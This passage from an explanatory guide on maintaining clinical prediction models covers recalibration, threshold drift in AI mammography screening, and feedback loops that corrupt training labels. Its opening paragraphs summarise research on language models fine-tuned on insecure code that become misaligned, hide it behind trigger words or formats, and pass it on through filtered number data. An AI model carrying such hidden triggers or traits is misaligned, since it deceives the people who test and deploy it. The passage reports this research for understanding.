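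The effect can be hard to find. Models gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked for output in a programming format, which resembled the training data. Some models that had seemed normal gave such answers only in that format. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. Both problems are latent because the models would pass a test of ordinary questions.

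Inspecting the training data is not a complete safeguard either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had the resulting model generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187 (the section on murder in California's penal code). Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a person checking that dataset would have seen only numbers.

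## What can go wrong when a model is recalibrated?

Recalibration can change what happens to thousands of people at once, even though it leaves the model's own parameters alone and so does not reshuffle individual answers as retraining does. A correct recalibration can also become outdated within weeks if somebody alters the equipment that supplies the model's input.

### What the two numbers do

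The usual formula is Platt scaling again, written for probabilities instead of raw scores:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p') = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(p), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's original probability and $p'$ is the corrected one. The logit turns a probability into log-odds, so 50 per cent becomes 0, and 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) becomes about −2.2. Adding $a$ shifts every case by the same amount in log-odds, which raises or lowers all the risks together. A value of $b$ above 1 spreads the risks out, as in the intensive-care study, and a value between 0 and 1 pulls them towards the middle.

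The fitted values also show how the model was wrong. A negative $a$ suggests that its predictions were too high overall, and a positive $a$ that they were too low, according to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*. If $b$ is below 1, the predictions were too low for low-risk people and too high for high-risk people, as *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* explains.

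Suppose a hospital offers a treatment to patients whose predicted risk is above 12 per cent, and a maintainer recalibrates the model with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$. A patient with a predicted risk of 10 per cent has odds of 0.111. The correction multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, which gives 0.183, a risk of about 15.5 per cent. The patient now qualifies for treatment, although nothing about them has changed. So does everyone else whose original risk was between 7.6 and 12 per cent. The hospital would have treated the same people if it had left the probabilities alone and lowered its threshold to 7.6 per cent.

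If the old predictions were too low, these patients should have had the treatment all along, but if the maintainer got $a$ wrong, they are having it unnecessarily. Comparing AUCs, as the *Klebsiella* developers do before redeployment, cannot show which is true. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does not change even if the maintainer typed −0.5 instead of 0.5 for $a$.

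Whether one number is corrected or both can matter as much as their values. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* recalibrated a model that predicts whether a stroke patient will be living independently after six months. Fitting only $a$ gave 0.869, which would raise a prediction of 90 per cent to 96. Fitting both numbers gave $a = 0.628$ and $b = 0.470$, which would lower the same prediction to 84 per cent and raise one of 10 per cent to 40. The model passed a standard test of calibration only after both numbers were fitted.

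Maintainers can also use the same name for different operations. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* updates the intercept, $a$. *K-CVD as the Best-Calibrated ASCVD Risk Equation Among Three Country-Specific Equations*, a comparison of equations for cardiovascular risk, also calls its simpler method intercept-only recalibration, but it divides each probability by the ratio of predicted to observed events. The two methods give similar results at low risks but not at high ones. Multiplying by 1.55 takes 10 per cent to 15.5, as in the example above, but it would take 70 per cent to an impossible 108.5. The shift in log-odds takes 70 per cent to 79.

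For many products, maintainers adjust only the decision threshold and leave the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model scores 1,000 people, 10 of whom have a disease. At a threshold of 0.2, it flags 9 of the 10 and 190 healthy people. At 0.4, it flags 7 of the 10 and 60 healthy people. Raising the threshold spares 130 people a false alarm but misses two more cases. Unless the model separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, every threshold produces missed cases, false alarms or both, and somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case.

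### A software upgrade in Grampian

Grampian, in north-east Scotland, is part of a national programme that invites women aged about 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. Two people read each set of images, and if they disagree, a third decides. Researchers ran images from 55,916 screenings, dating from April 2016 to March 2019, through Mia, a commercial cancer-detection product from Kheiron Medical Technologies. The images were old, so Mia's output affected nobody's care. Two of the researchers worked for Kheiron but did not control the data.

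Mia gives each screening a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron had preset the recall threshold at 0.1117. With that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7 per cent of the women for further tests, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0 per cent. Mia's AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the women well, but the threshold was wrong for these images. The images all came from one model of mammography unit, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, on which Mia had not been evaluated before. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on several other machines, including an older Hologic model.

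The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 screenings from Grampian, which the company used to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. With this threshold, the researchers found a second problem when they plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each mammography unit. The rate rose abruptly and stayed high, from a date that differed between units. It was between 8.3 and 13.2 per cent before the jump and between 23.8 and 38.6 per cent afterwards.

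They found the cause in the image headers, the technical data that a machine stores with each image. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that unit's software. Four of the five units were upgraded during the study, at different times, while Mia stayed at the same version. The upgrades seem not to have affected the human readers. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8 to 6.9 per cent before the upgrade and from 2.5 to 7.9 per cent after it, and the reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed.

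The staggered upgrade dates make this good evidence about the cause. If more women with suspicious breast changes had started to attend, the rate would have risen at all the units at about the same time, and the first reader would probably have recalled more of them too. If engineers had upgraded all the units on one day, the researchers would have found it much harder to separate the upgrade's effect from the effects of other changes in the service.

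Kheiron now calculated two thresholds, 0.2712 for images made before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images made after it. A score of 0.35 therefore leads to recall if the image was made with the old software, but not if it was made with the new. The site's first threshold, 0.2938, lay between the two because it came from a mixture of both kinds of image.

On the 45,444 screenings that Kheiron had not used for setting thresholds, the two new thresholds reduced Mia's recall rate from 48.3 to 13.0 per cent. Mia would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that the screening service had found, down from 298, so its sensitivity fell from 98.3 to 91.4 per cent. It made about 16,000 fewer false recalls, roughly 760 for each extra cancer missed. Most screening programmes would probably accept that trade-off, because no service can call back half of all women. The first human reader found 261 of the 303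 cancers and recalled 5.4 per cent of the women, less than half the recalibrated Mia's rate.

### A moving target in London

The Grampian researchers had screening results and follow-up to calibrate on, but maintainers of a live system often have to act before the outcomes are known. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In the winter of 2023–24, they connected Google's mammography system to two London screening services with 12 sites between them. Google Research is among the authors' employers. The system ran silently and did not influence readings or recalls.

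The team set the first threshold using historical images, most of them from around 2016. After about two weeks, it compared the system's recall rate with the first human reader's. Recall rate was a stand-in for accuracy because nobody knew yet which women had cancer. The team wanted the system to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader, and the predicted number of disagreements needing a further decision to stay below 2.5 times the usual rate. The system's recall rate was well above the first limit, so the team raised the threshold.

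| Service | Period | System's recall rate (%) | First reader's recall rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First threshold | 11.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | Adjusted threshold | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | First threshold | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | Adjusted threshold | 10.0 | 4.7 |

After the change, service 1 was exactly at the limit and service 2 was still 5.3 points above its first reader. The first reader's rate also changed at both services, though only the system had been recalibrated. At service 1 the first period had only 1,358 screenings, so the rate of 3.8 per cent is based on about 50 recalls, and chance alone could shift it by a percentage point in either direction. Kelly and colleagues report large variation from week to week in both the system and the readers, and more cancers per screening in the second period than in the first. Part of the change in the table may therefore be due to differences in which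 women attended.

Several things had changed since 2016, including the equipment. In the team's larger study of old images, the system recalled 10.9 per cent of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Grampian, and 6.3 per cent of those imaged on the older Lorad Selenia. The human readers had become more specific, especially at service 2, which made the system look worse by comparison. Kelly and colleagues did not separate the contributions of equipment, readers and women. They expect a new threshold to compensate for moderate drift but say that large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

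The AUC was 0.98 in both the old images and the live trial, which suggests that, as in Grampian, the model ranked images well and the threshold was the main problem. But the whole trial included only 73 screen-detected cancers, too few to show how the new threshold affected detection at each service. A team that sets its threshold by recall rate can see within weeks that false alarms have fallen, but the cancers missed as a result may take years to appear.

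### A new version behind the same cut-off

A threshold can also lose its meaning when the manufacturer updates the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of one product, Transpara, on the same 117,709 Norwegian screenings. Transpara gives each screening a score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. The manufacturer calibrates the scale so that roughly equal numbers of screenings receive each score, as *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* explains for an earlier version.

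This design keeps the workload steady from one version to the next. Version 1.7 gave 10.1 per cent of the screenings a score of 10, and version 2.1 gave 10.7 per cent that score. A maintainer who watched only that share would have seen almost no change.

The set of screenings that scored 10 changed considerably between the two versions. Of the 737 cancers that the Norwegian programme found at screening, 642 scored 10 with the old version and 689 with the new one, a clear improvement. Of the 737, 58 rose to 10 and 11 dropped below it. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a screening that found nothing. Of 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 dropped below it, so the total scoring 10 only changed from 90 to 89.

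These 35 drops are what Yan and colleagues call negative flips. They matter most where a service uses a score of 10 to decide how much attention a screening gets. In a Swedish trial of version 1.7, two radiologists read the screenings that scored 10 and one read the rest. Under that rule, if the score of a screening with cancer falls from 10 to 9, one radiologist reads it instead of two. For 20 of the 24 interval cancers whose scores dropped, neither Norwegian radiologist had seen anything suspicious, so a high score might have been the only warning.

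The new version also gave a score of 10 to more women whom the programme had recalled and found to be healthy, 963 compared with 774. Larsen and colleagues point out that the effect on real recall rates is unknown, because radiologists would see the scores and make their own decisions. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the result may differ on others.

A user organisation often can't tell from a version number whether it needs to recalibrate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, used Transpara 1.7.3 without recalibrating it because the manufacturer said it contained the same algorithm as 1.7.0. That may well be true, but the study would have had to run both versions on the same images, as the Norwegian team did, to confirm it.

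### Finding out what has changed

When a recall rate jumps, the population, the equipment or the model may have changed, and each needs a different response. If more women really have cancer, the old threshold may still be right, and raising it would prevent correct recalls. If someone has upgraded the scanners, the service may need a threshold for each software version. If the manufacturer has updated the model, old and new scores are no longer comparable, and the maintainer has to set the threshold from scratch.

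The mammography studies suggest some ways to tell these changes apart. A change in the women who attend should affect human readers as well as the model. The effect of an equipment change should depend on which machine was worked on and when. Running the old and new models on the same stored images isolates the effect of a model update. The London trial shows that none of these checks is decisive alone, because its readers, equipment and attendance all differed from 2016.

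Recalibration depends on good records of the equipment, which are hard to keep. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected image headers from 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom over 14 months. The systems included seven models of machine, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. Some sites had customised image processing, and one had settings that were named after the site and appeared nowhere else. Siemens machines used between 80 and 150 per cent of the standard X-ray dose, which affects how grainy an image is. The audit did not test how these differences affect a machine-learning model's scores, and some probably have no effect.

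Each manufacturer stores the image-processing settings in a different part of the header, often as a string of letters and numbers without a key. Most suppliers publish notes on what an upgrade changes, but the notes are not always comprehensive. Even the version number of the Grampian upgrade is uncertain. The researchers there recorded a move from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mackenzie and colleagues identify the upgrade as version 1.10.0.412, which raised the X-ray dose for smaller breasts and offered new processing of the breast's edge. The two accounts cannot both be right as they stand, so a maintainer elsewhere who wanted to watch for the same upgrade would not know which number to look for.

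The people who install such an upgrade may not know that a cancer-detection model depends on their work. Mackenzie and colleagues want screening services, medical physicists and manufacturers to plan changes together, partly because some upgrades cannot be reversed if they harm the model's performance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, concludes that a programme buys one version of a model calibrated for particular hardware, and that both the model and the hardware change during the contract.

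### Which data to calibrate on

Once maintainers know what has changed, they need cases that resemble those the model will now process. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, measured what happens if the cases differ. Using screenings from three Swedish regions and three cancer-detection models, they compared the results of thresholds deliberately set on unrepresentative data with those of thresholds set on representative data.

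The make of the machine mattered most. With a threshold set on images from GE machines, the models detected 11 to 33 per cent more cancers than intended on images from Philips machines, and their false positive rate rose by 63 to 442 per cent. At worst, they flagged more than five times as many healthy women. With a threshold set on Philips images and used on GE images, false positives fell by 39 to 78 per cent, but the models detected 13 to 33 per cent fewer cancers. This second error is more dangerous because a service might welcome the lighter workload and not look for a reason.

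A less obvious mismatch can arise when researchers need many cancers for calibration and collect them from different years than the healthy cases. When Schurz and colleagues combined cancers from later years with healthy women from earlier ones, the resulting threshold roughly doubled the false positive rate (an increase of 87 to 130 per cent). They attribute this mainly to different machines and software versions in the two periods.

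False positives rose by 27 to 35 per cent when the calibration data left out the women with the densest breasts, who made up only about 3 per cent of those screened. The AUC did not change significantly, so a maintainer who used it to check the calibration data would have concluded that the missing women made no difference.

Recent local cases from the same machine and software version are the obvious ones to use for recalibration, but they are scarce just when a service needs them. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one in a hundred cases, so in the weeks after an upgrade a service has very few cancers on the new kind of image. In Grampian, Kheiron needed 35 extra cancer cases from one unit to make its threshold for the new software less sensitive to chance. The researchers there considered letting screening centres set their own thresholds, but they thought many would lack the data or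 the expertise and suggested national datasets instead.

Schurz and colleagues found that a sample with extra cancers, statistically reweighted to the true proportion, gave results close to those from a full year of screenings with about one eighth as many images. This method reduces the number of healthy cases a service has to process, but someone still has to find the cancers.

### When a new threshold hides a fault

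A maintainer can produce any recall rate by moving the threshold. Even a model that gave women random scores would recall 5 per cent of them at a suitable threshold, and it would find about 5 per cent of the cancers. A normal recall rate after recalibration therefore shows that the maintainer calculated the threshold correctly, but not whether the model can still recognise cancer.

In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found a case where this distinction mattered. They tested ProFound AI, a commercial iCAD product that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss screenings from three kinds of machine. They first chose the best single threshold for all the machines, 23, and then the best threshold for each kind.

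| Machine | Own threshold | Flagged at 23 (%) | Flagged at own threshold (%) | Cancers flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 37 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 67 of 74 | 65 of 74 |
| GE | 30 | 22.7 | 17.2 | 19 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Philips | 16 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 23 of 35 | 27 of 35 |

Overall, with separate thresholds, the model flagged 12.7 per cent of screenings instead of 18.6 per cent, and it flagged two more cancers. The thresholds worked as hoped on the Siemens and GE machines. On the Philips machine, the typical score was 3, compared with 10 and 8 on the others, and lowering the threshold to 16 brought the flagged share closer to theirs. But the model still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the radiologists, who read the same images without it, had missed two.

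The cancer results revealed the problem with the Philips machine. The flagged share alone would have suggested that it was fixed. Blum and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too few Philips images, but they also mention image processing and other technical differences as possible causes. They say that some services may need to stop using the model on certain machines, even though its licence covered all three. The number of cancers was small. The team also chose and tested the thresholds on the same screenings, which tends to make thresholds look better than they are, so the Philips result could be worse on independent data.

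The three models in the Swedish study performed better on Philips images than on GE images, so Philips machines are not generally bad for such models. This kind of fault depends on the combination of model and machine, so a maintainer can't predict it from the machine alone.

The rule for choosing the threshold can also cause problems. Blum and colleagues used the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, and so gives a percentage point of each the same weight. In their data, one point of sensitivity corresponds to 1.3 cancers and one point of specificity to about 225 healthy women, so the rule implicitly weights one missed cancer the same as about 170 false alarms. A screening service may or may not agree with that weighting, but it should make the decision deliberately rather than leave it to a formula.

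Before changing a threshold, a maintainer needs to know whether the model still ranks cases as well as it did. If the AUC on recent cases from the affected machine is as good as before, as it was in London overall, a new threshold is a reasonable repair. If the AUC has fallen, the maintainer should look for the cause in the images or the model, because no threshold can restore the lost information. With few recent cancers, the AUC may be too uncertain to settle the question, and it is safer to keep human double reading in place than to guess.

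A new threshold can also outlast the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose a service raises its threshold to 0.4319 after a scanner upgrade, as in Grampian, and the manufacturer later releases another version that restores the images' old appearance. Scores would drop, and some cancers would now fall below the threshold and be missed. The recall rate would also fall, which staff could easily mistake for an improvement.

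## When does an update make a model less accurate?

When a new threshold or a recalibration is not enough, a maintainer can refit the whole model to recent cases. The refitted model will usually match those cases better than the old one, but it may do worse on future patients. This can happen if there are too few recent cases to estimate all the parameters, or if people acting on the old model's output have changed the outcomes in the records.

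### Too little new data

In the United States, the Lung Allocation Score helps decide who receives a donated lung, partly by estimating whether a patient would survive the first year after the transplant. It came into use in 2005 and was updated only twice in the next decade, in 2010 and 2015. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) simulated the effect of more frequent updates. They fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to give log-odds, to 2,853 patients given transplants between 2007 and 2009. They then went through the next six years, updating the model on one group of patients and testing it on the next. Each quarter had about 456 patients, of whom about 60 died within a year. The death rate had fallen from 17.8 per cent in the earlier period to 13.2 per cent, so the original model predicted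 too many deaths.

The table compares quarterly updates with updates every two years. Each update uses only the data collected since the previous one. A lower Brier score is better.

| Strategy | Parameters re-estimated | Brier score, quarterly | AUC, quarterly | Brier score, two-yearly | AUC, two-yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Correct the intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
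| Correct intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Refit everything | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.114 | 0.601 |

Quarterly refitting did worse than never updating on every measure except the Brier score, where the difference was not statistically significant. It gave a lower AUC, and its predictions were far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.021 (the ideal is 1), compared with 0.791 for the model that was never updated. Schnellinger and colleagues nevertheless conclude that every form of updating improved on never updating. Refitting performed nearly as well as the simpler corrections when the researchers updated every two years, or when they added seven older quarters of data to each new one.

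Refitting did badly because it had to estimate 15 parameters from about 60 deaths. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine that was one of the model's inputs, so those quarters contained no information about its weight. A standard approximation shows how this kind of error grows:

$$\text{expected error} \approx \text{lowest error the model could reach} + \frac{k}{2n}$$

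Here $k$ is the number of parameters the maintainer re-estimates and $n$ is the number of cases. The error is the average log loss, $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With 456 patients, the last term is 0.001 for one parameter and 0.016 for 15, so refitting has to reduce the error by at least 0.015 more than an intercept correction does to be worthwhile. With two years of data (about 3,650 patients), the term for 15 parameters falls to 0.002. The approximation assumes many cases per parameter, so with only four deaths per parameter the real penalty was probably larger.

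Schnellinger and colleagues also tried a procedure that tests each quarter whether the data justify a correction or a full refit, but it did not solve the problem. It left the model unchanged in 12 of the 24 quarters but selected a full refit in five, and the AUC was 0.575. The simulation also favoured frequent updating, because in practice a maintainer would have to wait a year to find out which of a quarter's patients had survived.

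Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, varied the amount of new data directly. Their score uses 14 questions from a survey of American school students to estimate whether a student reports having attempted suicide in the past year. It does not predict future attempts. They fitted it to the 2015 survey and applied it to four later surveys, up to 2023. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four. In 2017, the attempt rate was 82.5 per cent of what the score estimated. Students' answers that year pointed to a slightly higher risk than in 2015 (data drift), but students who gave the same answers reported fewer attempts than before (concept drift), and the second change had the larger effect.

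Ma and colleagues then updated the score using samples of 250 to 4,000 students from each later survey, repeating every experiment 50 times. A sample of 250 typically included 19 to 27 students who had attempted suicide. Refitting on 250 students lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and raised the Brier score by about 0.005. In all 50 repetitions for every survey, correcting only the intercept gave a better AUC and Brier score than refitting.

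For example, suppose that 12 of the 250 students said someone had threatened them with a weapon, and that 4 of the 12 reported an attempt. By chance, that number could easily have been 2 or 6, so the estimated risk for such students could be from 17 to 50 per cent. The intercept depends on all 22 attempts in the sample, a number that would typically vary proportionally less, between about 17 and 27.

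With 1,000 students, correcting the intercept met the researchers' standard for good calibration in 76 to 88 per cent of repetitions, depending on the survey. Correcting the slope as well met it in 66 to 84 per cent, and refitting in 22 to 70 per cent. With 2,000 students, correcting the intercept met it in at least 92 per cent. These figures apply to this score and this survey, and a rarer outcome would require more people.

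Even a one-parameter update can make a model less accurate if there is nothing to correct. The 2015 score was already well calibrated for the 2021 survey, and updating it with a small sample mostly added random error. Starting from a newer model did not reliably help either. When Ma and colleagues fitted a model to each survey and applied it to the next, only one of the three models met their calibration standard.

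### When treatment changes the records

Collecting more cases does not help if using the model has changed their outcomes. For example, a hospital model might flag patients whose predicted risk of deteriorating is above 50 per cent. Suppose it flags 100 patients who would all deteriorate without extra treatment, and the treatment prevents 60 of them from deteriorating. The records then show 100 patients with very bad readings, of whom 40 deteriorated. Of another 100 patients, unflagged because they had milder signs and a predicted risk of 45 per cent, 45 deteriorated.

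A model refitted to these records estimates a risk of 40 per cent for the sickest patients and 45 per cent for the others, so it ranks the sickest patients as safer. It flags neither group. If staff rely on it to decide who gets extra treatment, the next 60 patients who could have been saved by that treatment will deteriorate.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) identifies a source of miscalibration when a new score replaces one that has been driving interventions. The new model correctly estimates the risk of patients who receive extra treatment, but staff will read its output as the risk without that treatment. This happens even though neither the records nor the maintainer's work contains a mistake.

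The new model would do better on an ordinary test. On recent records it looks perfectly calibrated, whereas the old model seems to overestimate the risk of the sickest patients by a factor of 2.5. A monitoring program could raise an alert about the old model because the treatment it prompted was working. Correcting only the intercept would not help, because it would also lower the predicted risk of the milder patients, for whom 45 per cent was correct.

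### Simulations with intensive-care records

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem with the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes the methods and results in more detail.

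In the retraining experiment, the researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. For a fixed share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if treatment had saved them. They then retrained the model, reset its threshold so that it identified 90 per cent of deaths, and moved on to the next period.

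After one retraining, the model had lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity. In the 2022 version, specificity was 0.44 if the model had no effect on care and 0.27 if it prevented 5 per cent of the deaths it correctly predicted. For every 1,000 survivors, that means 730 false alarms instead of 560. The model did poorly in that period even with no effect on care. Averaged over all the retrainings, the same 5 per cent effect reduced specificity from 0.60 to 0.48.

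A model can also damage the training data for a different one. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal, and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training records, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If clinicians prevented half of the injuries that the kidney model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths became survivals in the simulated data. The new model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity, depending on how effective the kidney model was. Its developers might not know that the kidney model had affected their data.

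In the last experiment, both models ran at the same time. When a clinician acted on one model's prediction, the treatment changed the patient's condition, so the researchers counted the other model's earlier prediction as invalid. When clinicians acted on 10 per cent of correct warnings, about 1 per cent of the 23,053 predictions became invalid. At 75 per cent, more than half did. Each model's effective accuracy, the share of predictions that were both valid and correct, fell by between 1 and 28 per cent. Part of this loss comes from how the researchers defined validity, since a prediction can still be right after a change of treatment. They recommend that hospitals issue new predictions after each such change.

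### How realistic the assumptions are

Vaid and colleagues combine clinicians' compliance and the effect of treatment into one rate. A rate of 5 per cent is plausible, since it could mean that clinicians acted on half of the correct warnings and saved a tenth of those patients. The results at low rates matter most because the highest rates are implausible. If a model correctly predicted 90 per cent of deaths and clinicians prevented half of those, mortality would fall by 45 per cent, which would be extraordinary in intensive care.

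The simulation behind those results also includes neglect, in which staff pay less attention to patients whom the model rates as low-risk. It changes the outcome from survival to death for 1 per cent of the patients correctly rated as low-risk. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would otherwise die, a model with a specificity of 0.44 might catch 90 of the deaths. At the 5 per cent rate, treatment would save four or five of those 90 patients, and about four others would die from neglect. The model rated these others as low-risk, so it would now miss 14 of about 100 deaths instead of 10. To catch 90 per cent again, the maintainer would have to lower the threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Neglect may therefore explain part of the 39 per cent loss, although Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harms the model even with little or no neglect.

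Some researchers consider diagnostic models immune to this kind of change because treatment cannot alter a diagnosis that a patient already has, but this is only partly true in cancer screening. A woman who isn't recalled doesn't get a biopsy, so if the model and the readers miss her cancer, her records show no cancer until someone finds it.

### When a model's errors become labels

Acting on a wrong prediction can make it come true. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore give painkillers instead of treatment, the patient may die. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10 per cent of whom had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the clinicians trusted it, the simulation recorded a death, and the next update trained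 the model on that label.

With correct labels, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. When the labels included the updated model's false alarms, it did worse than the one that was never updated. In another test, the false positive rate rose with successive updates, although the researchers reset the threshold each time to keep the rate at 20 per cent. They set the threshold on data in which many false alarms already counted as deaths, so the rate looked lower than it was. The AUC hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

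Updating on only the most recent data made the false positive rate rise fastest, while retraining on everything collected so far slowed the rise. Keeping older records therefore helps against both feedback and the random errors in the transplant study, but the model then adapts more slowly when medicine really changes.

The worst case in this simulation assumes that clinicians follow every wrong prediction and that every one comes true. With a false positive rate of 20 per cent, 180 of the 900 patients who would otherwise have survived would die, raising deaths from 100 to 280, an increase any hospital would notice. The effect was much smaller when the simulated clinicians were sceptical. A mild form seems more likely where staff record the label after seeing the model's output, as with a suspected diagnosis, because the label can then be wrong without any extra deaths. In *Error Amplification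 When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam and colleagues say that updates are essential but risk amplifying a model's errors unless maintainers take steps to prevent it.

In Vaid and colleagues' simulated retraining experiment, successful treatment made the retrained models underestimate risk, whereas in Adam and colleagues' simulations, false alarms made the model predict more deaths. A maintainer therefore has to know how staff respond to the output before deciding which way to correct the model.

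### When feedback stays within limits

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this process levels off in a simpler situation, where a model's answers go straight into its later training data. For example, people might post photographs with tags that a model suggested, and the developer might then collect those photographs to train the next version. In each round, the data grow by $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model. They track a bias, such as how far the share of cooking pictures that the model tags as showing women exceeds the true share.

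Suppose that each newly trained model has at most $\delta$ more bias than its training data. In the long run, a share $k/(m+k)$ of the data carries the previous model's bias $b$, and the rest carries none. In the worst case, the bias settles where

$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}\,b + \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

The bias can grow to at most five times $\delta$ if the model labels 80 per cent of the new examples, and at most twice $\delta$ if it labels half, however many rounds follow. These limits hold only if people label a steady supply of examples, the distribution of inputs does not change, and $\delta$ does not increase as the data grow.

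A limit is only useful if $\delta$ is small. In one test, half of the small images showed dogs, and the model supplied 80 per cent of new labels. Over 90 rounds, the share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points, and accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the training set was growing. In a set of photographs of activities associated with women, people had labelled 70 per cent of the subjects as female, but the first model predicted 90 per cent. Here $\delta$ was 20 points, so the limit of five times $\delta$ was 100 points, more than the share could rise. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97 per cent as female.

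The difference depends partly on how a model answers when it is unsure. Suppose that two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one third show doctors. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels everyone as a nurse, so the next training set contains more nurses than before. A model that answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the proportion stable, but it labels only 56 per cent of individual photographs correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the first model.

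This mathematical limit does not apply directly to hospitals, because treatment changes patients' outcomes, and often their later test results, rather than copying the model's answer into the records. Maintainers still need a continuing supply of cases that the model has not influenced.

### Keeping some data free of the model's influence

Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record which predictions clinicians act on. Most other remedies depend on this information, but few current systems collect it. The researchers say a hospital would have to stop using its model until it had a suitable system. Staff would also have to say whether a prediction had influenced them, which they may not know.

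With such a record, a maintainer can leave the affected patients out of the training data. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment into clinical practice* (Colacci, 2025) cautiously concludes that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could help. In the hospital example above, however, this removes all 100 of the sickest patients, leaving the new model no examples of patients with such readings. If the hospital has not recorded which predictions people acted on, the maintainer may have to remove every patient the model flagged. Alternatively, the maintainer can keep these patients and add an input that marks when somebody acted on a prediction. In Vaid and colleagues' simulations, models relied too heavily on this input and did worse on later patients. Neither method fully restored the lost performance, and when the kidney model had been highly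 effective, neither made a noticeable difference to the new model trained after it.

A hospital could also hold some cases out by hiding the model's output for a random share of patients, who would receive the usual care. Their outcomes would show the risk without the model's influence. If the hospital in the example did this for 10 per cent of its patients, staff would get no warning about roughly 10 of the 100 sickest. Unless staff noticed the danger themselves, about six of those 10 would deteriorate when the extra treatment could have prevented it. Ten cases would also be too few to refit a model with many parameters. The ethical objection to withholding warnings is weaker while nobody knows whether the model helps, so the best time to collect such cases is before or during a gradual introduction. Adam and colleagues object to the related idea of adding randomness to the model's decisions,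 because clinicians would stop trusting a model that gave different results for similar patients.

Modelling the treatment allows every patient to receive it. The maintainer estimates what would have happened without the treatment and trains the model on those estimates. If trials show that the treatment prevents 60 per cent of deteriorations, the 40 observed among the 100 patients imply that there would have been 40/0.4, or 100, without it. But if the maintainer assumes 50 per cent, the estimate falls to 80, and if they assume 70 per cent, it rises to 133, which is impossible among 100 patients. Trial results may not apply to the hospital's own patients, and if every flagged patient receives the treatment, the local records contain no untreated flagged patients to check the estimates against.

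### Updating or leaving the model alone

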